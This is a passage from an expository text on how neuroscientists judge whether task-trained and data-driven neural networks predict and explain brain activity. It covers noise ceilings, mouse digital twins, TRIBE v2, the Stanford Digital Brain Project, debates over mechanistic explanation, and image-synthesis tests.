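To compare a task-trained network with a neuron, researchers show the same pictures to both. For each picture they note the neuron's response y and the activities x₁ to x_k of the k units in one layer. On one set of pictures, they choose the weights that bring

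ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

as close as possible to y. Each neuron gets its own weights, while the network itself stays fixed. A layer often has more units than there are pictures, so to avoid fitting noise, researchers penalise large weights or first reduce the units to a smaller number of combinations.

They then calculate the correlation between ŷ and y on held-out pictures. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in y that ŷ accounts for, once its scale is adjusted. In data-driven networks, a similar weighted sum usually forms the last layer, and training sets its weights along with those of the other layers.

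As with the simple neuron models in the previous section, researchers have to allow for responses that vary between repeats of the same stimulus. Suppose that the part of the response that depends on the picture has a variance of 1, and the variation between repeats has a variance of 3. Two repeats then correlate at 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so researchers can use the correlation between repeats to estimate how much of the variance depends on the picture. A perfect model would correlate with a single response at only √0.25, or 0.5, a limit called the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.4 reaches 80 per cent of the ceiling and explains 64 per cent of the explainable variance (0.16 of a possible 0.25). Averaging ten repeats would cut the noise variance to 0.3 and raise the ceiling to 0.88.

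The mouse study in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* makes a correction of this kind. The researchers recorded from 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex of six mice. The test used 500 pictures, each shown ten times, and they scored only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to those pictures. Excluding the others is sensible because dividing by a ceiling near zero gives a meaningless number, but the score then describes only about half of the recorded neurons.

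### Different networks with similar scores

Because the weights are free, very different networks can get nearly the same score. Suppose a neuron's noiseless response is the brightness of the left half of a picture plus the brightness of the right half. Network A has one unit for each half. Network B has one unit for the sum of the two brightnesses and another for their difference. Network C has a single unit, for the left half only.

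The fit gives A's units the weights 1 and 1, and B's units the weights 1 and 0. Both networks predict the neuron's response perfectly, although only B contains a unit that responds exactly as the neuron does. C ignores half of the picture but still predicts well, because in photographs the right half is usually bright when the left half is. If the brightness of the two halves varies equally and correlates at 0.9, C's prediction correlates with the neuron's response at 0.97.

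Testing the models on artificial pictures whose halves vary independently would distinguish C from A and B, because C's score would drop to 0.71, but it would not distinguish A from B. To do that, researchers would have to match the neuron to a single unit instead of using the weighted sum. B would then still score 1, and A would score 0.71. But this rule is probably too strict for real brains, because neurons do not match one for one even between two mice.

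In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared how well 224 networks predicted human brain scans. Networks with very different architectures and training goals did about equally well, and the pictures a network was trained on made more difference.

### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) took the data-driven approach in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recording more than 900 minutes of neural activity from eight mice watching film clips, many from action films. The mice's neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires, and a microscope tracked the glow of thousands of neurons at once. The mice could run on a treadmill during the films, and a camera tracked their eyes.

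*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting network into five modules. The perspective module uses eye position to estimate what the mouse saw of the screen. The modulation module accounts for running and pupil size, which are correlated with changes in how strongly neurons respond. The film then passes through the encoder, which has ten convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Some filters also extend through time and can detect patterns lasting up to 12 time steps. A recurrent module then carries information forward from earlier frames. Finally, for each recorded neuron, the readout module selects a location in the recurrent module's output and takes a weighted sum of the features there.

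All the mice share the encoder and the recurrent module, but each has its own readout. To make a twin of a new mouse, Wang and colleagues left the shared core unchanged and trained only the parts specific to that mouse. This required much less recording than training a network from scratch to the same accuracy.

The core was trained only on natural films, but the twins also predicted responses to artificial stimuli, such as noise patterns and fields of dots that drift together. Physiologists use such stimuli to measure which direction of movement a neuron prefers, and the preferences Wang and colleagues measured in the twins agreed well with those in the mice. This is a harder test than a held-out clip from another film because the images have different statistics. A network like C, which relies on a regularity of ordinary pictures, would fail it.

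Bertram and colleagues put the model's score at about 70 per cent of the noise ceiling. The score is a correlation, so the model explained roughly half of the explainable variance. The 70 per cent figure is easy to confuse with the result of the minimodel study, whose networks explained over 70 per cent of the variance itself with only two convolutional layers. The tasks also differed, since one study used films and the other still pictures.

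One digital twin modelled a mouse from the MICrONS project. The project recorded from about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, then used an electron microscope to reconstruct the same tissue, including some 500 million synapses. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare the twin with the anatomy. Bai (2025) reports in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* that the twin predicted the locations and cell types of thousands of neurons, and the connections between them.

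The network's readout describes each neuron by a location in the visual field and a list of feature weights. The network does not output any anatomy, so Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a neuron's type from its weights. They trained it on neurons whose type they knew, and it classified other neurons better than chance. The result shows that neurons of different types respond differently to films, and that the weights capture some of the difference.

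Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the same two-part description to study wiring. They found that neurons with similar feature weights were more likely to be connected than the closeness of their branches would predict. Having similar locations in the visual field did not add to this. The twin was useful because it separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds, and does so in the same way for every neuron.

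### TRIBE v2 and human brain scans

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so models of the human brain mostly predict functional MRI scans. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026. TRIBE v2 combines the two approaches by feeding the internal activity of networks trained on other tasks into a new network trained on brain scans.

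TRIBE v2 uses three existing networks, with their weights fixed, to process what the person saw and heard. A language model receives each word of the transcript with the 1,024 words before it, an audio network receives the soundtrack, and a video network receives the last four seconds of film. TRIBE v2 samples their activity twice a second, compresses it and passes it to a transformer, which combines information across a window of 100 seconds. A final layer converts the result into a predicted signal at 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 small volumes deeper in the brain. Blood oxygen peaks about five seconds after a stimulus, so d'Ascoli and colleagues shifted the scans by that amount.

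The model has a separate final layer for each person in the training data. Ten per cent of the time, training uses a shared layer instead, which can then predict the average response of people who were not in the training data.

Meta trained the model in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) on data from 25 people, who spent a total of 451.6 hours in the scanner. Four of them account for 268.7 of those hours, during which they watched the series *Friends* and several films. The other 695 people in the dataset, which Meta describes as having more than 700 volunteers, were used only to test the model. They listened to stories or watched films in four further studies.

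D'Ascoli and colleagues compared the model's prediction for these new people with their average response. In the dataset with the clearest signal, from 176 people in a more powerful scanner, the correlation was nearly 0.4, about twice the correlation between a typical participant's own scan and the group average. In every test dataset, the model's prediction was closer to the group average than most individual scans were.

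This result is less impressive than it sounds, because an individual scan contains noise and a model's prediction does not. In the example of the noisy neuron, a single response correlates with the true average at 0.5. A model that correlates with that average at 0.6 does better than the single response, but still fails to explain 64 per cent of the variance. TRIBE v2's scores are also correlations that have not been corrected for a noise ceiling. If a typical person's scan correlates with the group average at about 0.2, and the noise is independent between people, a perfect model should correlate with the average of 176 scans at above 0.9. A correlation of 0.4 would then leave most of the shared response unpredicted. Some of the shortfall may come from regions that respond little to films.

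Comparing TRIBE v2 with simpler models is more informative. The main baseline was a linear model that received the same activity from the same three networks, so any advantage had to come from how TRIBE v2 combines that activity. TRIBE v2 did significantly better on all the datasets. After brief further training on at most an hour of scans from each new person, it scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained on that person alone. Its accuracy also rose with the amount of training data, with no sign of levelling off.

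High scores can come from predicting scanner artifacts instead of brain activity. Scanner signals drift slowly over a session, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the network could use its long time window to exploit this drift, which raised its score in regions that are otherwise hard to predict. When they removed the drift from the data, the scores fell considerably.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also used TRIBE v2 to simulate experiments. Neuroscientists locate the regions involved in recognising faces, for example, by flashing pictures of faces and of other things and subtracting the response to the other things from the response to faces. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave the model pictures from an earlier study of this kind, its predicted maps correlated significantly with the measured ones and included the known regions for faces, places, bodies and written characters. The model also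 correctly predicted that the left side of the brain responds more strongly to sentences than to word lists. It had been trained on films and stories, so flashed pictures were a new kind of stimulus for it. But the researchers chose effects that were already well established. Their results therefore show that the model can recover known findings, but don't show how often it would correctly predict unknown ones.

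To save memory, the model averages the video network's activity over the whole image, which discards information about where things are. d'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to harm its predictions in early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field. The model also has no input for touch, smell or balance, and it treats the person as a passive observer.

### What researchers found inside the twins

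Bertram and colleagues studied the mouse network of Wang and colleagues as a physiologist would study an animal. They showed it 88 patterns of stripes, lines and dots drifting in eight directions, and recorded how units at each stage responded over time. They then compared these responses with earlier recordings from the retina and primary visual cortex of mice.

Different patterns produce clearly different activity in both the retina and the cortex. In the first layer of the encoder, the activity they produce overlaps. The recurrent module separates the patterns best and most resembles the visual cortex, but the separation weakens again in the readout.

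The encoder also has a group of units with no counterpart in the retina, which respond strongly to every pattern. *Manifolds and Modules* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, traced these units to padding, the border that a convolutional network adds around an image so that its filters can work at the edges. The group disappeared when the researchers sampled only units from the centre. It is a by-product of the engineering, but it is present whenever the network runs and affects the input to later layers.

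The readout also differs from the brain in that its units fall into separate clusters and respond almost identically within each cluster, whereas real neurons of one type vary. The network adds up many of these uniform features to produce outputs that range smoothly from one kind of response to another, as neurons in the visual cortex do, but too many of the outputs respond only briefly. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the model is only a "partial digital twin" because it predicts responses reasonably well but processes stimuli differently from the mouse. They suggest adding recurrent connections to the early layers and restricting the features in the readout.

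The comparison with the retina is somewhat unfair, because Wang and colleagues trained the model to match neurons in the cortex, and nothing in that training required its early layers to work like a retina. The mismatch matters mainly if someone uses those layers to model earlier stages of vision. The brief responses count more directly against the model because they occur in its outputs, which are supposed to match neurons, although the recordings used for comparison came from a different experiment.

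Whereas Bertram and colleagues examined a single model, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues compared eight smaller twins of the mouse's primary visual cortex in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (May 2026). They trained all eight on the same recordings from three mice running freely in an arena, and varied only the part that processes the image. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to extract information from its hidden units. In one test, the classifier had to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

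| Twin | Correlation with held-out responses | Contrast test | Orientation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design by Xu and colleagues | 0.527 | 0.908 | 77.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.906 | 61.4% |

These two twins predict neural responses almost equally well, and a classifier can detect a faint target about equally well from either, but it can read orientation much more accurately from the first. Someone who chose between them by prediction score alone would have no reason to expect this difference, and might draw different conclusions about how the cortex handles orientation depending on which twin they used.

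Prediction scores were still informative. Across the eight twins, those that predicted neural activity better also tended to do better on the tests, with correlations of 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for direction of motion. With only eight networks, the correlation for direction of motion could be due to chance. The better predictors also spread their activity over more independent patterns, as the mouse's visual cortex does. Lima and colleagues therefore recommend using such tests alongside prediction scores.

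In TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues looked for separate patterns in the final layer, which maps the model's internal activity onto the brain. The five main patterns closely resembled five known brain networks, including those for hearing, language and vision. The resemblance reveals little about how the model computes its predictions, because any model that predicts brain scans well has to reproduce these networks in its last layer. Regions of the same network tend to be active together, and neuroscientists had already found such networks by applying the same kind of analysis directly to brain scans.

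When retrained on only one of its three inputs, the model had the best average score with video and the worst with text, but text gave the best predictions for large parts of the prefrontal cortex. Using all three inputs helped most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, where it improved on the best single input by up to 50 per cent. This fits earlier evidence that the region combines information from different senses.

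### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The Transmitter reported that Meta, Neuralink and Stanford University all released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains in 2026. Stanford announced its project on 2 November. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team hopes to record about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours each, compared with 67 for the four people who contributed most to TRIBE v2. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

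The project will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity well but cannot track rapid changes in it, while a helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields tracks activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one scanner and then the other, so the model will have to combine recordings made at different times.

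The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to build a model that predicts in detail how a brain will respond to any sensory input, task, disease or treatment. The institute plans to test the model on held-out conditions and other laboratories' data, compare it with simpler models, and make the data and models freely available to researchers. It also proposes that a model required to match two kinds of brain scan, as well as behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

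This last proposal is the most doubtful. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of firing among them would produce the same signals in both scanners. A model trained on those signals can still output one detailed pattern, but researchers cannot tell from the scans alone whether it is the right one. They could test it against recordings from epilepsy patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

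The clinical aim raises a similar problem. Daniel Yamins, who now works on the Stanford project, told Chan that the team wants to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Recordings of people watching and describing scenes do not include such interventions, so separate experiments will have to test the model's predictions about them. The Transmitter reported that questions remained about whether the project was scientifically useful and feasible. In mid-November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit its first participants.

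## Whether a network that predicts the brain explains it

Networks trained only to recognise objects can predict neural activity along a monkey's visual pathway. Some neuroscientists conclude that these networks process images much as the brain does. Critics answer that accurate predictions can have other causes. They also argue that artificial units are too unlike neurons for the network to count as a mechanistic model. A unit has no membrane and fires no spikes, and it can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which real neurons rarely do.

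### A looser demand for matching parts

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that these differences need not matter. Rosa Cao is a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins led the 2014 study that found the match between networks and monkeys. They accept the mechanists' 3M requirement that a model's variables and dependencies correspond to parts and causal relations in the system. They add two conditions specifying how detailed the parts must be and what counts as correspondence, and call the result 3M++.

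One condition is that the model is a "predictively adequate runnable abstraction". It must take the kind of input that the real system receives, including new examples, and produce the behaviour of interest, and it should include only the detail needed to do so. A model of object recognition must therefore take something like the pixels of a picture. A diagram with one box for each brain area fails because it can't be run on a picture. A model that is given the object's category in advance also fails, and in the 2014 study such models predicted the inferior temporal cortex less well than the network did.

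Requiring a model to be runnable guards against leaving out too much, but it can't show that the model does the task the way the brain does, so Cao and Yamins also require transform similarity. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so anyone who speaks of "the" visual cortex already assumes some way of translating one animal's activity into another's. For the higher visual areas, researchers usually assume that each neuron in one monkey responds like a weighted sum of the neurons in the same area of another monkey. Cao and Yamins propose using the same kind of translation between a model and a monkey as between two monkeys. If translating between animals requires weighted sums, researchers may also use them to compare a model with a monkey, but they may not use anything more flexible.

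A weighted sum cannot reproduce the output of a nonlinear stage. Suppose that two neurons at one stage are each either on (1) or off (0), and that a neuron at the next stage fires only when both are on. A weighted sum that gives 0 when neither neuron is on, and 0 when only one is on, must have a constant of 0 and two weights of 0. It therefore also gives 0 when both are on, when it should give 1. In monkeys, when brain areas are compared using weighted sums, area V4 in one animal resembles V4 in another much more than it resembles the inferior temporal cortex of the same animal.

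The network's steps from one stage to the next must also match the brain's. If researchers translate the activity in one layer of the network into V4 activity and then apply the brain's next step, they should get the same result as if they had run the network's next step first and then translated.

These conditions exclude some very accurate models. In theory, a network with a single enormous hidden layer can approximate anything a deep network does, but it has no intermediate stages to match to V4. Cao and Yamins also exclude the deep network that imitates a single cortical neuron, because its seven layers don't correspond to seven parts of the cell. They exclude networks that predict the folded shape of a protein for the same reason. The Hodgkin–Huxley model meets the conditions if its variables are taken to represent parts of the ion channels.

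### Layers and brain areas

Cao and Yamins think layered vision networks satisfy the conditions, though imperfectly. The networks take photographs as input and recognise what is in them. Their layers also match brain areas in the right order. The 2014 results showed matches for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, and later studies matched early layers to early visual areas. Each match uses a weighted sum.

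Cao and Yamins also argue that a model should only have to predict a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do. Unpublished results suggested that the correlation between monkeys is about 0.8, which means that one monkey's neurons would explain about 64 per cent of the variance in another's. The 2014 network explained 50 per cent of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex, which would be 78 per cent of that limit. Cao and Yamins give 87 per cent, apparently because they did not square the ratio of the correlations. They call the shortfall "not just a mere trifle" and say that closing it may require feedback connections, which these networks lack.

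Cao and Yamins want a translation that works in both directions, but the usual scores measure only how well the network's units predict the neurons. A network that contains everything the neurons respond to could also contain a thousand features that no neuron responds to and still score well, because the fit would give the extra features a weight of zero. In 2025 Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested the other direction by predicting the units of networks from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. Many units in networks with good ordinary scores could not be predicted from the neurons. When one monkey's neurons were used to predict another's, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

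Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tested the match between network layers and brain areas more directly in 2022. They translated recorded brain activity into the format of one layer, replaced that layer's own activity with it, and checked whether the rest of the network could still recognise the object. If early brain areas performed the same function as early layers, their activity should have been most useful when inserted early. Instead, activity from every area, including the early ones, worked best when inserted into a late layer. The layer that best predicts an area's activity therefore does not necessarily perform the same function as that area.

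3M++ is a reasonable standard for a model that leaves out membranes and spikes, but these results suggest that the vision networks do not yet meet it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply the standard to language models and conclude that current ones fall short as accounts of how people actually use language. They still value these models as how-possibly explanations, because if a network learns a grammatical pattern without an inborn rule that was thought necessary, the rule isn't necessary. Cao and Yamins make a similar claim for vision. Before 2014 it was an open question whether a chain of simple stages without feedback could recognise objects and also predict firing rates along the pathway reasonably well, and the networks showed that it could.

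### Explanation by task

Even a network that matched the brain stage by stage would be hard to understand. Cao and Yamins reply, in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), that people can understand a system by knowing what it had to do, as well as by following its steps. The task can explain why the system has one form rather than another.

Their first example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, whose simple cells respond to striped patches that the Gabor formula describes. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a small network on natural images to transmit its input accurately while keeping the total activity of its units low. The units came to respond to patches much like Gabor's, although nobody had designed them to. This suggests that V1's simple cells respond as they do because V1 has to represent natural scenes with little activity.

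But neither the Gabor formula nor Olshausen and Field's network matches V1 exactly, and an early layer of a deep network trained to recognise objects predicts it better than both. Cao and Yamins conclude that V1 is best understood as the front end of a longer system that has to recognise things. This explanation is more accurate but harder to use. The Gabor formula shows what would happen to edge detection if the cells for one orientation were missing, whereas the deep network has to be run to find out.

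The argument depends on how many different systems could do the task. If every system that does it well must have much the same form, the task explains that form, but if very different systems could do it equally well, the form that evolution reached is largely an accident. Cao and Yamins expect harder tasks to leave fewer solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. Almost any circuit can tell a bright screen from a dark one, so this ability reveals little about the circuit, but far fewer circuits can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle.

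The evidence for this principle is mixed. The best support comes from networks trained on different tasks. Turning faces upside down makes them much harder for people to recognise, and the effect is larger than for most other objects. In 2023 Katharina Dobs and colleagues found the same effect in networks trained to tell people's faces apart, but not in networks trained to recognise objects. This is good evidence that the effect results from the demands of identifying faces, because it depended on the training task, which researchers can change in networks but not in human evolution.

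For the visual pathway as a whole, the task is less certain. In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues trained networks on photographs without category labels, and some predicted the pathway about as well as networks trained to categorise. These networks are more plausible models of how infants learn, but their success means categorisation is not the only task that leads to a good match. In 2023 Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues found that as networks became more accurate on a standard set of photographs, they became worse at predicting neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which also counts against a simple link between task and brain. This may be because monkeys did not evolve to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and the best networks now do it in ways no animal needs. But anyone who defends the networks this way has to name the real task before checking which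 networks match the brain. Otherwise they could pick any task that gives a good score and call it the explanation afterwards.

### The case against

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the most thorough case against these networks in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Most evidence for the networks comes from studies that show the same photographs to a network and to a person or animal, then measure how well the network predicts the brain's responses. Bowers and colleagues object that these studies don't vary one feature of the pictures at a time, so the prediction score can't show which features produced it. An object's shape, texture and background usually go together in a photograph. A network that uses texture can therefore predict the responses of a brain that uses shape, just as the imaginary network that saw only the left half of each picture could predict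 a neuron that responded to both halves.

Marin Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that a network can score highly as a model of the brain without using the same visual features. They added a small patch to each photograph, in a position that gave away the object's category, and trained a network that came to rely on the patch. They placed the patches close together for categories that produce similar activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. They then used another common way of scoring models, which is to compare which pictures produce similar activity in the network with which do so in the brain. The match was close, although the network was using the patches and the monkeys had never seen any. Real photographs don't contain such patches, so the experiment doesn't show that the published scores arose in this way.

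Bowers and colleagues therefore want to judge networks by experiments from psychology, in which researchers vary one thing and hold the rest constant. They argue that networks reproduce almost none of the results. In one such experiment, published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 96 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave it 22 per cent of the time.

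Another test concerns crowding, the difficulty of seeing something when other things surround it. People look at two short vertical lines, one above the other, and say whether the lower one is shifted left or right. A square drawn around the lines makes this much harder. But if the square is one of a row of identical squares, the task becomes easier again, apparently because people see the squares as a group and the lines as something separate. In 2020 Adrien Doerig and colleagues found that adding squares did not improve the performance of standard feedforward networks.

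Many researchers replied. James DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues agreed that the networks are incomplete but argued that any rival theory should also be a model that takes pictures as input, and that a common set of tests should include both psychological and neural results. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so one network's failure is little evidence against another. Doerig's group, for instance, reproduced the effect of the extra squares with capsule networks, which repeatedly group features into objects.

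Newer networks support this reply for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already raised the rate at which ResNet-50 chose shape over texture to 81 per cent by training it on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, chose shape 87 per cent of the time. That year Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos also used Imagen, which generates pictures from text, as a classifier by checking which label best helped it reconstruct a picture. It chose shape 99 per cent of the time.

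So the preference for texture was specific to certain networks and their training, not a limit of deep networks in general. However, a reply that treats networks as a language also weakens the original evidence, because a good score, like a failed test, is then evidence only about the network tested. Passing the texture test also doesn't show that ViT-22B or Imagen finds shapes the way people do. Bowers's group has since released MindSet: Vision, a collection of pictures for testing networks on 30 psychological findings, which makes it harder to answer the criticism one result at a time.

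### What a model attributes to the brain

Part of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues say that anyone who asks whether a deep network explains a phenomenon should define explanation, name the phenomenon, specify which features of the model are supposed to be true of the brain, accept that an explanation can be partial, and say what has to be intelligible and to whom. Craver, who helped formulate 3M, is a co-author.

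On this advice, the texture results count against the claim that ResNet-50 categorises objects as people do, but not against the claim that the visual pathway consists of successive nonlinear stages. Sexton and Love's result counts against the claim that specific layers match specific brain areas. The difference in the number of units between a layer and a brain area doesn't matter, because nobody claims that the brain area has the same number as the layer.

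Colaço and colleagues also distinguish two things that may be hard to understand, the network itself and the weighted sum that links it to the neurons. Better tools for looking inside networks would help explain the network, but not why a particular weighted sum of several hundred units behaves like one neuron.

The advice removes some false disagreements, but it also lets modellers respond to each failed test by attributing less of the network to the brain. If they end up claiming only that vision happens in stages, they add little to what anatomists knew before deep networks. To avoid this, researchers would have to state, before running a test, what they attribute to the brain.

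### Controlling neurons with synthetic images

Held-out photographs are a fairly easy test because they resemble the photographs used to fit the model. In 2019, two groups used networks to design images and checked whether those images had the intended effect on real neurons.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo recorded from V4 in monkeys and fitted weighted sums of a trained network's units to the responses. They then kept every weight fixed and adjusted the image instead. Starting from a random image, they repeatedly calculated how a small change in each pixel would alter the predicted response of one recording site, and changed the pixels to increase that response. The resulting images looked like swirling textures, not objects. When the monkeys saw them, the typical site responded about 39 per cent more strongly than to any of the natural images in the study. The researchers also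 designed images to excite one site while keeping the others quiet. This partly worked, even for sites that responded to overlapping parts of the visual field.

Edgar Walker, Andreas Tolias and colleagues did something similar with V1 in mice, using a network trained entirely on recordings from mice. Textbooks say that a V1 cell responds most strongly to a patch of stripes, as in the Gabor model. The images the network produced often had sharp corners, checkerboards and other complex shapes, and they excited the neurons more than the control images did. Here an opaque model led to an easily understood discovery, which supports the view that explanation can follow from prediction. But the discovery didn't show how the neurons' inputs make them respond to these images.

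These experiments are a problem for Craver's argument that knowing a mechanism gives more control than a model that merely reproduces the phenomenon. Cao and Yamins could say that Bashivan's network does match the brain's parts, since it recognises objects through a series of stages and the researchers used an intermediate stage to model V4. They couldn't say this of Walker's network, which learned only to predict V1 and whose layers nobody had matched to the stages before V1. It still gave its users control over individual neurons, so a model can provide control without matching the brain's parts.

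However, the researchers exerted this control only by changing the picture. Because the picture was an input to both networks, the networks pass Woodward's test for changes to it, much as Snell's law does for changes to the angle of a light beam. They help explain why a neuron responded more to one picture than to another. But neither network has a variable to change if a researcher blocks the inhibitory cells in V4 with a drug. A biophysical model may have one, although two models that fit equally well can predict different effects, as with the crab circuit.

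Craver's argument still holds for changes to the parts of a system. For changes to a stimulus, it is hard to see what a mechanistic model of V4 would add in practice, since none comes close to this degree of control. Bashivan's network, however, explained nearly 90 per cent of the explainable variance for natural images but only a little over half for synthetic ones, so its score on held-out photographs overstated how well it modelled the neurons.

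### Controversial stimuli

Researchers can also use synthetic images to decide between two models. Suppose that two networks each classify 99 per cent of handwritten digits as people do. The networks can then disagree with each other on at most 2 per cent, so at most 20 of every 1,000 ordinary digits can help researchers choose between them. Researchers can instead build images, called controversial stimuli, to make the models disagree.

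Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in 2020. To build an image that model A classifies as a 3 and model B as a 7, a computer starts with random pixels. It calculates the probability that A assigns to a 3 and the probability that B assigns to a 7, then changes the pixels to raise whichever is lower. If A's probability is already 90 per cent and B's is only 20 per cent, the next changes raise B's. The process stops when both probabilities are high, and people then judge which digit they see. If most people see a 7, the image counts against A.

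In that study, people judged hundreds of such images and ordinary digits. Most of the models were discriminative, which means they learn only the features that separate one digit from another. A discriminative model might recognise a 7 by its sharp angle, its diagonal and its horizontal line. A generative model instead learns what each kind of digit looks like as a whole, and picks the digit that would best account for the image. A generative model best predicted people's judgements of the digits, and a hybrid of the two kinds did best for small photographs of objects. No model fully predicted people's judgements.

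This is stronger evidence than a difference in average scores because it reveals something about the type of computation. The two kinds of model can do equally well on ordinary digits, where a few telltale features are enough. Their responses differ when an image has the features of a 7 but doesn't look like one.

In August 2026, Kriegeskorte and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and the University of Luxembourg published a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* of methods that use stimuli on which models disagree. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte explains that models can do a task as well as people while solving it in an entirely different way, and that ordinary photographs may never reveal the difference. Researchers can build these stimuli for any sense or for other mental processes, and can compare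 the models' predictions with recordings from animals as well as with behaviour.

The method ranks only the models researchers put into it, so the top-ranked model may still be wrong, as the 2020 results show. It also can't distinguish between models that give the same answer to every possible image through different internal steps. For those, researchers have to compare the steps with recordings from inside the brain, which again raises the question of how to match units to neurons.

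In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues used a related test that needs only one model. They built images that produced the same responses in a network's later layers as a photograph of, say, a dog. Most of these images were unrecognisable to people, and often to other networks too. Each network was therefore insensitive, in its own way, to differences that people notice, which scores on ordinary photographs had not revealed.

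### Prediction, interpretation and the body

Most people in this dispute now accept that the networks predict well, but disagree about what else is needed to explain the brain. Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". She and Serre hold that a foundation model contributes to neuroscience only after researchers find out how it makes its predictions and connect this to theories of the brain.

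Centaur is a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics found that it could sometimes do so without being told what the task was, because people's choices follow patterns, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice. The participants could not have chosen this way, since they had to know what they were choosing between. Centaur does predict held-out participants better than older cognitive models, but part of that advantage comes from regularities unrelated to how people solve the task.

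Serre and Pavlick doubt that more data and computing power will close this gap, because brains got their mechanisms through a particular evolutionary and developmental history that large networks don't share. They suggest building some of the constraints from that history into the networks. They also think that studying a network can be useful even if the brain works differently. In some language models, adding a fixed pattern of activity to the pattern for "good" produces "bad", and adding it to the patterns for other words produces their opposites. Neuroscientists could look for a similar regularity in recordings of people reading. Even if they found none, they would have tested a specific idea about how the brain stores meanings.

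This is a sensible way to use a network, but it makes the network a source of hypotheses and not yet an explanation. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, takes a similar view. Researchers can treat AI companies' models as biologists treat fruit flies, altering them and watching what changes, even though the companies did not build them to explain the brain. They can also train a language model further on brain recordings to bring its internal activity closer to a person's. *Why neural foundation models work*, in The Transmitter, raises the less hopeful possibility that such large models will never yield ideas that people can easily think with.

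Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Mineault, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, debated these questions in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter, they also debated whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body matters because brains evolved to control bodies. The light that reaches an animal's eyes depends on where it has just looked, and the mechanics of its muscles and joints produce some of its movement. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs that could walk down a gentle slope without a motor or controller. Someone who modelled only the nervous system of a walking animal might credit neurons with movements that the legs would make without them.

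A study with a simulated body gives this argument some support. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo, Ölveczky and colleagues trained a network to move a virtual rat, with realistic weight and joints, so that it copied the recorded movements of real rats. To do this, the network had to compute the forces that would produce each movement in that body, which a network without a body would not have to do. Its activity predicted the activity of neurons in two movement-related parts of the real rats' brains better than any measurement of the rats' movements did, which suggests that these brain regions compute something similar.

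Not every model needs a body. The vision networks were built to model how a monkey recognises pictures that flash up for a tenth of a second while it holds its gaze still, a task that hardly involves its body. The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex takes running and eye position as inputs. It can therefore predict how movement changes the activity of neurons, but not how that activity leads the mouse to run or look elsewhere, which would change what it sees next. A model meant to stand in for a whole brain, as Stanford's is, would have to predict that too.

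## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

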